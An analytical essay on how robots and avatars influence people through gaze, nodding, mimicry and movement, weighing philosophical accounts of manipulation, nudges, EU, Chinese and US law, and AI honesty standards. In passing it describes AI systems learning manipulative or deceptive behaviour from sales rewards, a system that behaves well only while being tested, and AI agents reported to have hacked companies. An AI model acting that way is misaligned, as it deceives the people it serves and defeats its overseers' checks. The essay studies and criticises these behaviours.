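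| A robot looks sad at a child's choice | Children aged 6 to 11 | A very large effect in one pilot | The expression | Nobody |
| A guide robot leads the way during an alarm | Most adults | Strong in two staged evacuations, mixed in others | The robot, and sometimes little else | The evacuee, if the route is safe |
| A moving table is short instead of tall | Seated students | Weak | The table, but nobody mentioned its height | The survey's organisers |
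| A robot arm feints towards the wrong bottle | Online viewers and players | Several consistent studies | The movement, which 7 of 12 players thought was a deliberate trick | The robot's side in the game |
| A car pulls in front of a driver | Drivers in a simulator | One study | The car | The car's passengers |
| A robot stands outside a shop | Passers-by, especially children | Good for stopping, mixed for sales | The robot | The shop, where sales rose |

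In nearly every case, people saw the cue but could miss its effect on them or the reason the machine behaved that way. The main exceptions are the copied head movements and the table's height, and the evidence for these two is also some of the weakest. The strongest evidence is for influences people could clearly see, such as a robot leading the way down a corridor.

None of these machines offered an argument, but some, such as the guide robot, gave people evidence they could reasonably use. Influence without argument is therefore not always manipulative.

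### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both giving people reasons and forcing them, but they disagree about what it is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; March 2026 revision) groups most theories by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

In 2019, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum proposed an influential theory of the bypassing kind, which defines manipulation as hidden influence. The people being influenced are not conscious of what is affecting their decision and could not easily find out. Somebody must also intend to hide the influence and succeed, so a person who sees through the attempt has not been manipulated.

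Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is open. In one of his examples, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She may know exactly what he is doing. Klenk also objects that the theory makes whether an act counts as manipulation depend on the victim. On that view, a car seller has not manipulated a buyer who sees through his flattery, even if he behaved just as badly as he did with a customer who was fooled. Klenk worries that governments would then teach people to spot tricks instead of restraining the people who use them.

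Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, instead defines manipulation by what the manipulator is trying to do to someone's mind. Ideally, people's beliefs are true and they attend to the ones that matter for the decision at hand. Their desires match what they think they have most reason to do, and their emotions suit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals. Attention matters for robots because a robot's glance can make something seem more important than it is without creating a false belief.

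For Noggle, whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own view of the ideal. He compares this to lying, since people who say what they sincerely believe are not lying even if they are wrong. Likewise, an advertiser who sincerely believes in an emotional appeal is not manipulating, though the appeal may be wrong for other reasons. Someone who describes starving children vividly so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight is not manipulating either, and Noggle calls this counselling. In 2025 he revised his theory to define manipulation as causing mistakes, which include giving in to pressure against one's own better judgement.

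Klenk's alternative is that manipulation is careless influence. Under his definition, a person *M* aims to manipulate a person *S* if and only if:

- *M* wants *S* to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring this about; and
- *M* does not care whether the method shows *S* any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator may care whether the other person has good reasons to act, but not whether the chosen method reveals those reasons. Parents often influence small children this way, and Klenk suspects that this is often permissible. Calling an action manipulative in his sense therefore does not imply that it is wrong.

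### Nudges that people can see through

Many of the robots' cues resemble nudges. A nudge shifts what people choose by changing how the choice is presented, without forbidding options or making them much harder or more expensive to choose. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, classify nudges by whether they engage reflection and whether they are transparent. All nudges affect fast, automatic thinking, but some do this to engage reflection and others change behaviour without it. A nudge is transparent if the people it affects can reasonably work out its aim and method from the nudge itself. The table combines the two distinctions, using their examples.

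| | Transparent | Not transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Engages reflection | A picture of a fly in a urinal, which draws attention to aiming | Wording that favours one medical treatment |
| Works without reflection | Road markings that drivers recognise afterwards as an illusion | Smaller plates that make people eat less |

Hansen and Jespersen propose transparency as a test of whether a nudge manipulates. A guide robot that points to an exit passes because anyone can tell what it is meant to get them to do and how. The copying avatar fails, and it also influences people without making them reflect. The scripted robots in the picture game fail too. Players did think about whether the robots might be right, but they could not know that the robots had been programmed to agree.

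The merging car is not a nudge, because Hansen and Jespersen's definition rules out making the alternatives appreciably more costly in time, trouble or social sanctions, and the car makes holding speed extremely costly. The mention of social sanctions also matters for groups of robots, because if people go along with them only to avoid their disapproval, the robots have made disagreeing more costly.

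Telling people about an influence in advance does not necessarily make it transparent. Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised nudges, thought advance notice would not make subliminal advertising acceptable, because people still could not see the advertising at work. Similarly, if a shop announced that its avatars copy customers' movements, customers would know that copying might happen, but most still could not tell when it did.

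### Applying the accounts to an avatar, a robot majority and a car

Suppose a company tries to sell something using an avatar that copies customers' nods. Under the hidden-influence account, the company manipulates only the customers who don't notice the copying. The eight students who noticed it in the Stanford experiment would not count as manipulated, although the avatar treated them exactly like the others. If the copying has no effect, as Hale and Hamilton's second study suggests, then under this account the company manipulates nobody.

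Noggle and Klenk judge manipulation by the attempt, so the failed replications don't change their verdicts. On both accounts, a company that copies nods to make a product seem better would be acting manipulatively even if the trick never worked. Noggle's reason is that the company is trying to give the nods an importance they don't deserve, and Klenk's is that it doesn't care whether they show customers any reason to buy.

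The silent robots in the picture game influenced people openly. Players saw the robots' choices and could explain why they followed them, and only the script was hidden. This is not manipulation under a strict reading of the hidden-influence account, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes related theories, by Belohrad and by Whitfield, in which disguising the manipulator's intention can be enough. On Noggle's account, someone who programs three robots to agree and wants people to take this for three separate opinions is manipulating them, because the programmer is trying to create a false belief. If the robots had reached the same answer independently, their agreement would just be evidence. Klenk would also call it manipulation if the designer wanted people to switch whether or not the robots' card was the right one.

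Theories that treat manipulation as a form of pressure could also apply to robots that hide nothing. Peer pressure is one of their standard examples, because it makes refusal unpleasant without making it impossible. If the Plymouth children repeated wrong answers to avoid standing out, these theories would fit their case better than theories that treat manipulation as hidden influence.

The car that edges into a lane is hard to call manipulative, although it affects behaviour more forcefully than any nod. The other driver sees it, understands what will happen if they don't brake, and makes a sensible decision. Noggle (1996) distinguishes manipulation, which he compares to riding a horse, from changing another person's circumstances, which he compares to herding cattle. The car seems closer to coercion, because no reasonable person would accept a crash.

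This verdict changes if the car's threat of a collision is a bluff. Pandya and colleagues' safety rule makes it one, because a car that follows the rule would back out to prevent a collision even if the other driver didn't brake. If the designer relies on drivers not knowing this, the car influences them by creating a false belief, which Noggle's account would count as manipulation.

Klenk's definition may cover even a car that does not bluff. The car's planner chooses a movement because it predicts that the driver will brake in response, and it would choose that movement whether or not it showed the driver a reason to brake. The movement does show the driver an excellent reason, but the definition depends on what the influencer cares about, which makes it rather broad. If the car does something wrong, the wrong is probably that it takes priority by threatening a crash, and "carelessness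 about reasons" describes that poorly.

### One movement with four causes

Whether a shop robot's behaviour counts as manipulation depends even more on what caused it. Suppose a robot stands between two boxes of chocolates. As a customer approaches, it turns its head towards the more expensive box, and the customer buys that one. The movement could have any of four causes.

When a customer asks which box contains no nuts, the robot may answer by turning to point at a nut-free box that happens to cost more. The customer understands the gesture, and the designer included it to help people find things. But pointing can still mislead, for example if there is a cheaper nut-free box that the robot never points to.

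The movement may also be a fixed routine. The robot turns its head to the left every ten seconds to look lively, and the staff happened to put the more expensive box there. The movement still affects sales, but nobody is using it to influence anyone. If the manager notices the effect and starts stocking the most profitable box on the left, they are using the movement to sell, even though the robot's software and movements haven't changed.

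In a third version, the robot learned the movement by trial and error. Its developers rewarded it for sales, and it kept turning towards the more expensive box because customers spent more when it did. The developers wanted higher sales but did not choose this way of getting them.

Finally, the robot may turn because its camera has detected that the customer is hesitating. Its developers found that undecided people are the easiest to sway, so they programmed it to wait for a pause before looking at the more expensive box.

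| Cause of the movement | Hidden influence | Noggle | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | No | No | No |
| Fixed habit | No, because nobody intends it | No | No |
| Training that rewarded sales | Unclear, because nobody chose to hide it | Probably not | Yes, if the developers didn't care how it sold |
| Detected hesitation | Yes, if customers cannot tell | Yes, if the developers think the glance is no reason to buy | Yes |

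The accounts differ most over the trained robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible responses to a similar case, an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps those that increase purchases. Philosophers could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and conclude that the algorithm does not manipulate. Some say that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is only "manipulation-like". Others judge manipulation by a lack of concern about how the influence works, or blame designers who took too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour.

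For robots, it seems most useful to look at how much care the designers took. This does not require anyone to decide whether a robot has intentions, and it doesn't let a company escape responsibility by leaving the choice of tactics to a learning system. It also distinguishes developers who could not have foreseen the head movement, and who remove it when they find it, from those who see it in their sales data and keep it.

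The fourth robot is manipulative because its developers use a customer's hesitation to sell the more expensive box, whatever the customer needs. Using personal data is not enough on its own to make it manipulative. A good shop assistant notices when a customer is undecided and may offer to explain the difference between two products. A robot could use the same camera and measurement to give the customer reasons in the same way.

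A customer sees the same turn of the head in all four versions and could not tell them apart even by watching more closely. Noggle saw a similar problem with people. Others can seldom be sure of a manipulator's intentions, so he recommended encouraging people to feel guilty about their own manipulation rather than trying to punish it. A robot's intentions may be even harder to determine, but its development can leave better evidence. Developers can keep the reward function, the test results and a record of the behaviours they considered, which an investigator could use to distinguish the four versions.

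### Robots that nudge people for good ends

In the cases so far, the shop has gained from the influence, but a robot might use the same cues to benefit its user or other people. Borenstein and Arkin (2015), in *Robotic Nudges*, discuss whether companion robots should be allowed to nudge their users towards being "more ethical". They use the philosopher John Rawls's principles of justice to illustrate how robots could encourage "socially just" tendencies. Roughly, these principles require equal basic liberties and fair opportunities for everyone, and allow inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Such a robot might, for example, look pleased when a child shares toys with a playmate who has none.

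One argument for this idea is that robots may be good at it. Arkin told the news site Inverse that robots, unlike a phone or computer screen, can physically interact with people and be where people are. He compared the aim to the angel and devil on a film character's shoulders, but without the devil. The QTrobot pilot suggests that this influence can be strong, at least on children. By 2020, a committee of the engineering association IEEE was working on a standard for ethically driven nudging by robots, according to Aarhus University's *Ethical nudging of users while they interact with robots*.

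Another argument is that designers cannot avoid influencing people. A designer who knows that a robot's expression affects how children behave may have a duty to choose one that does some good. Hansen and Jespersen describe a version of this argument for cafeterias, where someone has to decide which food goes at eye level.

*Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice* (2019) proposes a milder form of influence. Its robots would nudge people towards contemplative practices recommended by Stoic philosophers, which are supposed to help people extend their concern to others over time. These robots would encourage people to reflect on how they treat others. A robot that looked sad when someone was selfish might change only that person's behaviour. For example, a child who shares to cheer up a robot may learn more about pleasing the robot than about fairness.

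Robots that promote health are a more practical example. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies in which robots encouraged people to exercise, eat better, take their medicine and so on. In 13 studies, the robot demonstrated an exercise for people to copy. Seven used gestures to make the robot more persuasive, five used eye contact and four had the robot come closer. Some robots raised a glass in a "cheers" gesture to get people to drink water.

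Raising a glass shows how far the accounts differ on well-meant influence. The gesture is not hidden, since everyone knows it invites them to drink. A designer who sincerely thinks people should drink more water would not be manipulating them in Noggle's sense. But the gesture gives nobody a reason to be thirsty, so Klenk might call it manipulation, though harmless.

Most of the health robots told people what to do or commented on how they did it. Robots gave feedback in 23 studies and praise in 20. In 12 studies they explained the health consequences of people's behaviour, but in only three they used counselling, which meant asking people to think about their own reasons for changing. Counselling best respects a person's judgement because a robot that asks, for example, what worries someone about their drinking leaves them to find the reasons themselves.

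Good aims do not make every tactic acceptable. In two of the studies, the robot said "Most people have taken something to drink", which invites people to conform. In another, it claimed to have similar ideas about exercise to the user's. The belief that the user and the robot have this in common is false, and under Noggle's account, a designer who deliberately creates a false belief acts manipulatively, even if the user benefits from exercising more.

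The review by Xu and colleagues did not assess how well any of this works, because the studies differed too much in their methods and in what they measured. In 25 of them, people met the robot only once, so any effect could have come from novelty. The researchers warn that persuasion by robots can cross from support into coercion. Repeated criticism or talk of health risks may leave people feeling guilty or patronised, and the researchers want future studies to measure such harm as well as compliance.

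It is harder to decide whose idea of a good end the robot should follow. The usual defence of government nudging is that it helps people reach goals they would choose for themselves. Hansen and Jespersen point out that these goals can be difficult to establish, because people may not have thought about them and their answers can depend on how the question is worded. A health robot could at least ask its user to set the goal, although only five studies in the review did so. The same defence is harder to apply to a robot that promotes justice, because it may ask users to give up something for other people's benefit.

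Supporters of nudges also say that people remain free to refuse, which Hansen and Jespersen find inconsistent. Nudges are supposed to be useful because people often don't reflect on what they do, so it is odd to rely on the same people to notice a nudge and resist it. Hansen added in Policy Options in 2013 that nudging also works when the aim is profit, as when a McDonald's employee asks whether a customer wants a large meal. A companion robot that learns to make people generous could use the same skills to sell to them, perhaps after a change of owner.

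The robot that urged students to keep inflating balloons raised their earnings, but that may not make its influence acceptable, since few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it does harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo argues that manipulating people into achieving their own goals still denies them the freedom to decide whether and how to pursue those goals. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who manipulates a friend out of returning to an abusive partner. He may be right to do it on balance, but it would have been better to find another way.

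A robot with a benevolent purpose can often avoid nudging people. If it is meant to get someone to take their medicine, it can explain why they should, ask what is stopping them and accept a refusal. Nudging is easier to defend when the person has asked for it, as people do when they set an alarm clock, and when they can easily turn it off.

### Why a robot's influence differs from ordinary social influence

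People affect each other whenever they spend time together, for example by smiling at customers, nodding at speakers or dressing up for interviews. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that even manipulation is not typically bad, since much of it eases awkwardness and helps people get along. If he is right, there may seem to be little reason to worry about a robot that nods or glances.

One reply is that people cannot excuse deliberate influence by pointing out that some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded underground train, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but a man is still not entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Hansen and Jespersen likewise reject the claim that people are "always being nudged", because it treats accidental effects like deliberate ones. However, this reply applies equally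 to a human salesperson who smiles on purpose. To show that robots raise a special problem, critics need to identify what differs when a robot smiles.

One difference is that machines can keep up these behaviours with almost no effort. A person who listens attentively for an hour gives up that hour, and a person who nags gets tired or runs out of patience. This limits how often people try to influence one another. It also makes some signals informative, since few people give so much attention to someone they don't care about. Software can nod all day, so its nods are no sign that anyone cares.

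A machine can also tune its behaviour to each person in ways that person cannot match. Human salespeople adapt to their customers too, but a customer can read a salesperson's face and guess what the salesperson wants. A robot's face shows only what its software displays. If the robot stores a record of every earlier visit and compares the customer with thousands of others, it may be able to predict when that customer is easiest to sway, while the customer knows almost nothing about the robot. None of the studies tested a system that does all this, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

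A small effect on customers can be worth a lot to a company that uses many robots. Suppose a robot's glance raises the share of customers who buy the more expensive of two boxes from 10% to 11%, and that box costs €2 more. A shop with 100 customers a day takes in an extra €2 a day. A chain with 1,000 robots, each meeting 300 customers a day, takes in an extra €6,000 a day, even though no customer loses enough to complain.

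Scale also makes such effects easier to discover. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that one-point rise, a researcher would need to observe about 15,000 customers with the glance and 15,000 without it. A single shop with 100 customers a day would need 300 days, and prices and seasons would change in that time. The chain could collect the same data in about a tenth of a day. It could then test other glances, pauses and distances, and keep whatever sold more, even if the difference was too small for any salesperson to notice.

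Central control also has an advantage. A manager who wants hundreds of clerks to stop pressuring customers has to persuade each of them, while a company can remove a head movement from all its robots with one update. Unlike with a clerk, the company can also check in advance what a robot will do.

Low cost, tuning and scale do not appear in the three definitions of manipulation, and none of them alone makes an influence manipulative. A robot could use all three to remind thousands of patients to take their tablets at the times that suit them best. These factors fit more easily into Cohen's view that manipulation is a matter of degree, which depends on features such as exploiting someone's weaknesses, lacking transparency and departing from what people expect in the situation. A glance that a system has tuned to one customer's hesitation has more of these features than a shop assistant's smile.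 Customers may learn to treat a shop robot's glance as advertising, but a patient has less reason to expect a sales pitch from a care robot at home, so on Cohen's view the same glance would be more manipulative there.

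## What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems, but only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Most influence by shop robots and avatars probably does not meet that condition. Some other rules require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, and others protect customers from unfair selling.

The main ban, Article 5(1)(a), has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain each part of the ban. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

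### The four conditions of the ban

An AI system falls under Article 5(1)(a) only if all of these are true:

1. Somebody puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must make people appreciably less able to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
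4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Typical subliminal techniques are images that flash by too quickly to notice and sounds too quiet to hear consciously. But the European Commission describes them more broadly, as techniques that leave people unaware of the influence, how it works or how it affects their decisions. One of its examples, drawing attention to one thing so that people overlook another, could apply to a robot's gaze. The Commission also warns that virtual reality increases the risk of subliminal manipulation, although the case it describes is a game with headgear that reads brain activity.

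An avatar's copied head movements fit the broad description better than the narrow one. Recital 29 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, refers to stimuli "that persons cannot perceive". People can see the avatar's head move but don't notice that it is copying them.

This difference may not matter, because the ban also covers purposefully manipulative techniques, which undermine people's free choice, for example by exploiting their biases. A technique can count as purposefully manipulative even if nobody intended the manipulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also points out. The European Commission says that a system may learn such techniques from its training data or because it is rewarded for using them. The Commission exempts merely incidental behaviour if the provider has taken appropriate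 precautions. Philosophers disagree about whether a robot manipulates customers if it has learned by trial and error to look at the more expensive chocolates. Under the Act, its developers could not defend themselves simply by saying that they never chose the tactic.

The Commission defines deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information. This can include behaviour as well as statements, since one of the Commission's examples is a system that detects when someone is testing it, stops misbehaving and starts again after the test. By the same reasoning, an avatar's nod could be deceptive if it falsely suggested that the avatar had understood.

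A minor influence does not meet the third condition. Authorities normally consider the effect on an average member of the affected group, but they can consider a particular person if the system tailors its manipulation to individuals. They can act before people's behaviour changes if scientific knowledge and other evidence make the effect likely.

The harm in the fourth condition can be physical, psychological or financial. Its seriousness depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. However, the Commission says the effect on individuals must always be material and significant.

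### A copying avatar and a shop robot

Suppose a shop's avatar secretly copies customers' head movements to get them to buy, and a robot in another shop looks at the more expensive of two boxes of chocolates when its camera detects that a customer is hesitating. The table shows how the conditions would probably apply to each case.

| Condition | Copying avatar | Shop robot |
|---|---|---|
| AI system in use | Yes, if a language model runs the conversation | Yes, if it infers hesitation from the camera |
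| Banned type of technique | Probably, because customers don't know how it influences them | Probably, if customers don't know that it reacts to their hesitation |
| Material distortion of behaviour | Doubtful, because attempts to repeat the original experiment mostly failed | Unknown, because no field study has tested a glance alone |
| Significant harm | Not from an ordinary purchase | Not from a box of chocolates |

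Some simpler machines may not meet the first condition. The Act does not cover basic automatic responses, so a program that only replays head movements after four seconds might not count as an AI system. A robot that turns its head on a timer might not count either, and the same might be true of a robot if a hidden operator controls everything it says and does.

The shop robot closely resembles one of the European Commission's examples of manipulation, an advertising system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Manipulation is illegal under Article 5(1)(a) only if the harm is also significant. A customer who spends €2 too much on chocolates has not suffered significant harm. If a chain of shops earned thousands of euros a day this way, the number of customers affected would make a finding of significant harm more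 likely, although each customer would still have lost only €2.

Larger purchases could meet the harm condition. The Commission mentions expensive medical treatments, unnecessary insurance and deceptive investment schemes aimed at older people. If an avatar sold these while copying its customers' nods, the financial harm could be serious enough. But an authority would also have to link the harm to the copying, which would probably be harder than showing that the avatar had misled customers about the product.

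The Commission also gives examples of hidden or emotional influence that it considers harmless enough to fall outside the ban. A therapeutic chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and a companion system may have a human-like design that makes it more engaging, as long as it does not cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm. On this reading, a health avatar could copy its users' movements to encourage them to exercise, even though some philosophers would call that manipulation.

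### Children, older people and emotion recognition

A related ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, disability, or social or economic situation. An authority does not have to show that the system impaired these people's ability to make an informed decision, because they may be less able to make one or to resist. The harm must still be significant.

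Two of the European Commission's examples involve machines with bodies. One is a toy that rewards children with virtual praise for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also mentions this toy. The other example is a robot for older people that forces them to do things against their will and seriously worsens their mental health. Neither example depends on gaze, posture or mimicry.

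This ban fits the evidence that children yield to robots more readily than adults do, but it would not stop a bakery robot from charming a child into asking a parent for a particular loaf. The ban also does not list loneliness as a vulnerability, though Article 5(1)(a) may cover a system that exploits it.

The Act is stricter about reading emotions at school or at work. It prohibits this except for medical or safety reasons, whether or not anyone suffers significant harm. A school could therefore break the law by using an avatar that infers pupils' emotions from their faces, even if the avatar only used this to decide when to nod. The Act does not cover systems built and used solely for scientific research, so it does not prevent experiments with such avatars.

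### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots, robotic pets and avatars in virtual reality among the systems this can cover. The interaction can be physical and wordless, but the system must be able to respond to what a person does. The robot that looks at the chocolates when a customer hesitates therefore probably needs a notice, but it probably wouldn't if it just turned its head on a timer.

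Providers do not need a notice if it is already obvious that the system is AI. Visible mechanical parts make this more obvious, but the European Commission wants the exception to apply only when there is almost no doubt. It also says that providers cannot rely on the exception if the public includes children or other vulnerable people for whom it is less obvious that they are interacting with AI. A robot at a shop entrance attracts many children, so its provider would be wise to include a notice that they can understand, and a line in the terms and conditions is not enough.

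The duty could prevent some of the tricks that Rosenberg predicted, because the Commission gives realistic avatars in augmented reality as an example of systems that need a notice. A man who knew that the couple praising their car in a café were avatars would have good reason to doubt that they owned it.

Disclosure would be less effective against copied nods. The students in the Stanford experiment knew that a computer controlled the figure, but most did not notice that it was copying them. Telling people that an avatar is AI does not tell them why it is nodding, and it does not make the avatar lawful if its use breaks another rule.

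The duty in Article 50 is also limited to AI systems that people may take for a person. It would not require a company to correct the mistake made by customers in the Osaka bakery, who thought the robot was autonomous when a voice actor was speaking through it.

The Act's notice requirement for emotion recognition could also apply to the machines in these studies. A business that uses emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, for example with a sign at the entrance. The Act's definition includes inferring people's intentions from biometric data, so it may cover a robot that detects hesitation in a customer's face. The notice doesn't have to explain what the business does with the information, although data protection law may require that.

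Businesses must also label deepfakes. The Commission counts realistic AI-generated people as deepfakes if they could pass as authentic, even if they depict no one in particular. A sales avatar whose face subtly resembles the customer's might therefore need a label. But the label would only identify the avatar as artificial, and the customer could still fail to notice the resemblance. Businesses that break any of these transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

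The Act also classes any emotion recognition it does not ban as high-risk, which brings further safeguards. According to Houthoff's *AI Act*, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems and added two new bans.

### Unfair selling

Consumer law is more likely than the AI Act's ban to apply to a shop robot, because consumer law does not require significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission explains that authorities need not prove that anyone's behaviour changed, and that even accurate information can mislead if a business presents it in a way that gives a false impression. In the 2024 *Compass Banca* case, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive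 biases can impair an average consumer's judgement.

In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the same court held that the decision can be to enter a shop, not only to buy something. This matters for robots because several drew people's attention or brought them inside without clearly raising sales.

Influencing a customer is lawful unless the practice is unfair. A robot's glance at a box of chocolates probably isn't unfair, since shops have always used lights and displays to draw attention to products. The case would be stronger against a robot that offered to find the best product for a customer and then pointed to the most profitable one, because the gesture would give a false impression of its advice. A robot that stood in a customer's way until they listened to a sales pitch might count as aggressive.

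An authority would have to show that an avatar's copying was likely to affect purchases, which would again be difficult because the evidence from the experiments is weak. The directive also covers only businesses dealing with consumers, so it would not normally apply to a guide robot in an office fire or a self-driving car that makes another driver brake. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, bans manipulative interface designs, known as dark patterns, but only on online platforms.

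### China and the United States

China regulates a type of service rather than a list of techniques. Its interim measures on human-like AI took effect on 15 July 2026, as Economic Information Daily reported in *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). According to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), they cover systems that simulate people's personality, thinking and communication style in continuous emotional interaction. These services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, provoke extreme emotions or promote harmful habits.

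A companion avatar that listens and nods every evening could easily fall under these measures. A shop robot probably would not, because the final version excludes customer service bots, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*. Developers of either may still have to comply with China's ethics rules of March 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the rules require expert review of certain high-risk AI activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. Such activities might include a study of which gestures make people most compliant.

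In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The ban covers more than spoken or written claims, so a misleading gesture could in principle violate it. State laws on AI companions are narrower. The law and policy site Just Security describes them as fragmented and focused on protecting children and preventing suicide, and argues that the country should also treat emotional dependence as a risk for adults. That change would still do little about brief encounters, such as a customer's two minutes with a shop robot.

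### Voluntary standards and enforcement

Engineering standards can be stricter than the law. The engineering association IEEE has worked on standards for machines that appear to recognise or share feelings, which it calls emulated empathy (7014), and for robots that nudge people (P7008). IEEE standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. They could still matter under the AI Act, because the European Commission recommends following industry standards as one way to prevent unintended harm.

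No public enforcement case appears to have concerned a robot's or avatar's nonverbal behaviour. *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (AI Law Wiki, 2026) reported no formal action over any of the AI Act's banned practices as of April 2026. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act more fully on 2 August. On 24 August, the office used its power to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models for the first time (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies.

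Cases about nonverbal behaviour may also be slow to appear because the behaviour is hard to notice. The authorities can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint, but a customer who has not noticed that an avatar is copying them has no reason to complain.

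## Honesty rules for behaviour as well as statements

People can deceive one another without saying anything. In one of Immanuel Kant's examples, someone packs their luggage to make onlookers think they are leaving on a journey. A lie is usually defined as a falsehood that someone states on purpose and does not believe. Deception is broader and includes any way of intentionally giving someone a false belief. A rule against lying would therefore allow both the packed luggage and a robot that nods at customers it has not understood.

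### Rules written for statements

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, proposed standards for AI systems that use language. They distinguish truthfulness from honesty:

- truthful: if the system states *S*, then *S* is true
- honest: if the system states *S*, then the system believes *S*

"Truthful AI" recommends enforcing truthfulness (saying what is true) rather than honesty (saying what one believes), because it is hard to establish what an AI system believes. A system could also satisfy an honesty rule by coming to believe whatever it benefits from saying. Since nobody knows every truth, the paper's standard forbids "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such.

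Evans and colleagues point out that a system with no beliefs that makes no statements meets both definitions automatically. A shop robot that silently looks at the more expensive chocolates would never break a truthfulness rule.

They knew that true statements can also mislead, and they would like AI systems to avoid this. But they left it out of their main standard because a rule against misleading would be too vague for developers to follow or for anyone to enforce consistently. Behaviour is even vaguer. A nod can mean "I agree", "I heard you" or "go on", and the person nodding may not have a specific one in mind.

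AI developers' rules go somewhat further than banning false statements. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, an earlier version barred a model from steering users by emphasising some viewpoints and omitting others. It also barred developers from presenting a model as neutral while secretly using it to push an agenda. These rules cover false impressions that a model creates with true statements, but Maginative's examples, such as questions about climate policy and taxation, all concern what a model tells people.

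Rules for a language model may also not cover a robot's behaviour, because other software often controls the robot's body. The avatar that nodded at people describing stressful events got its replies from an OpenAI model, but a separate program made it nod about every seven seconds. The model could have followed every honesty rule while the nodding gave a false impression.

### A formal definition that covers gestures

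In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues published a definition of deception that applies to any action, spoken or not. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. An agent *S* deceives an agent *T* about a claim if:

1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision;
2. *T* believes the claim, and it is false; and
3. *S* does not believe the claim.

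The definition describes belief and intention in terms of behaviour, so nobody has to decide whether a machine has a mind. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. It intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting, which roughly means that it would be willing to act differently if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

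Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game in which a weak player pretends to be strong by defending its position. The game's scoring also applies to a robot's nod. Suppose a shop robot understands 90% of customers' questions and can tell when it has not understood one. It can nod or tilt its head as if puzzled. The customer then waits for its help or goes to a clerk. The customer wants to wait only if the robot has understood. In training, the robot gets two points if the customer waits and one point if its gesture matches whether it understood. The table shows its score when it has not understood.

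| Robot's gesture | Customer waits | Customer goes to a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Nods | 2 | 0 |
| Tilts its head | 3 | 1 |

Customers wait after a nod and leave after a tilt, so the robot gets two points for nodding and one for tilting. It therefore learns to nod every time. Trusting the nod is still the customers' best choice, because the robot has understood them nine times out of ten.

In the remaining cases, the nod meets all three conditions. The robot nods to make the customer wait, because if customers always waited, it would tilt its head instead and score three. The customer acts as though the robot had understood, and would have gone to a clerk if they had known it hadn't. In the formal sense, the robot does not believe it has understood, because it would nod whether or not it had.

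This definition covers deception that a robot has learned without anyone programming it to deceive. It does not apply to a simple timer, because an agent, under this definition, must be something that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. The avatar that nodded every seven seconds could not deceive anyone in this sense, but a designer who chose the timer to make people feel understood could.

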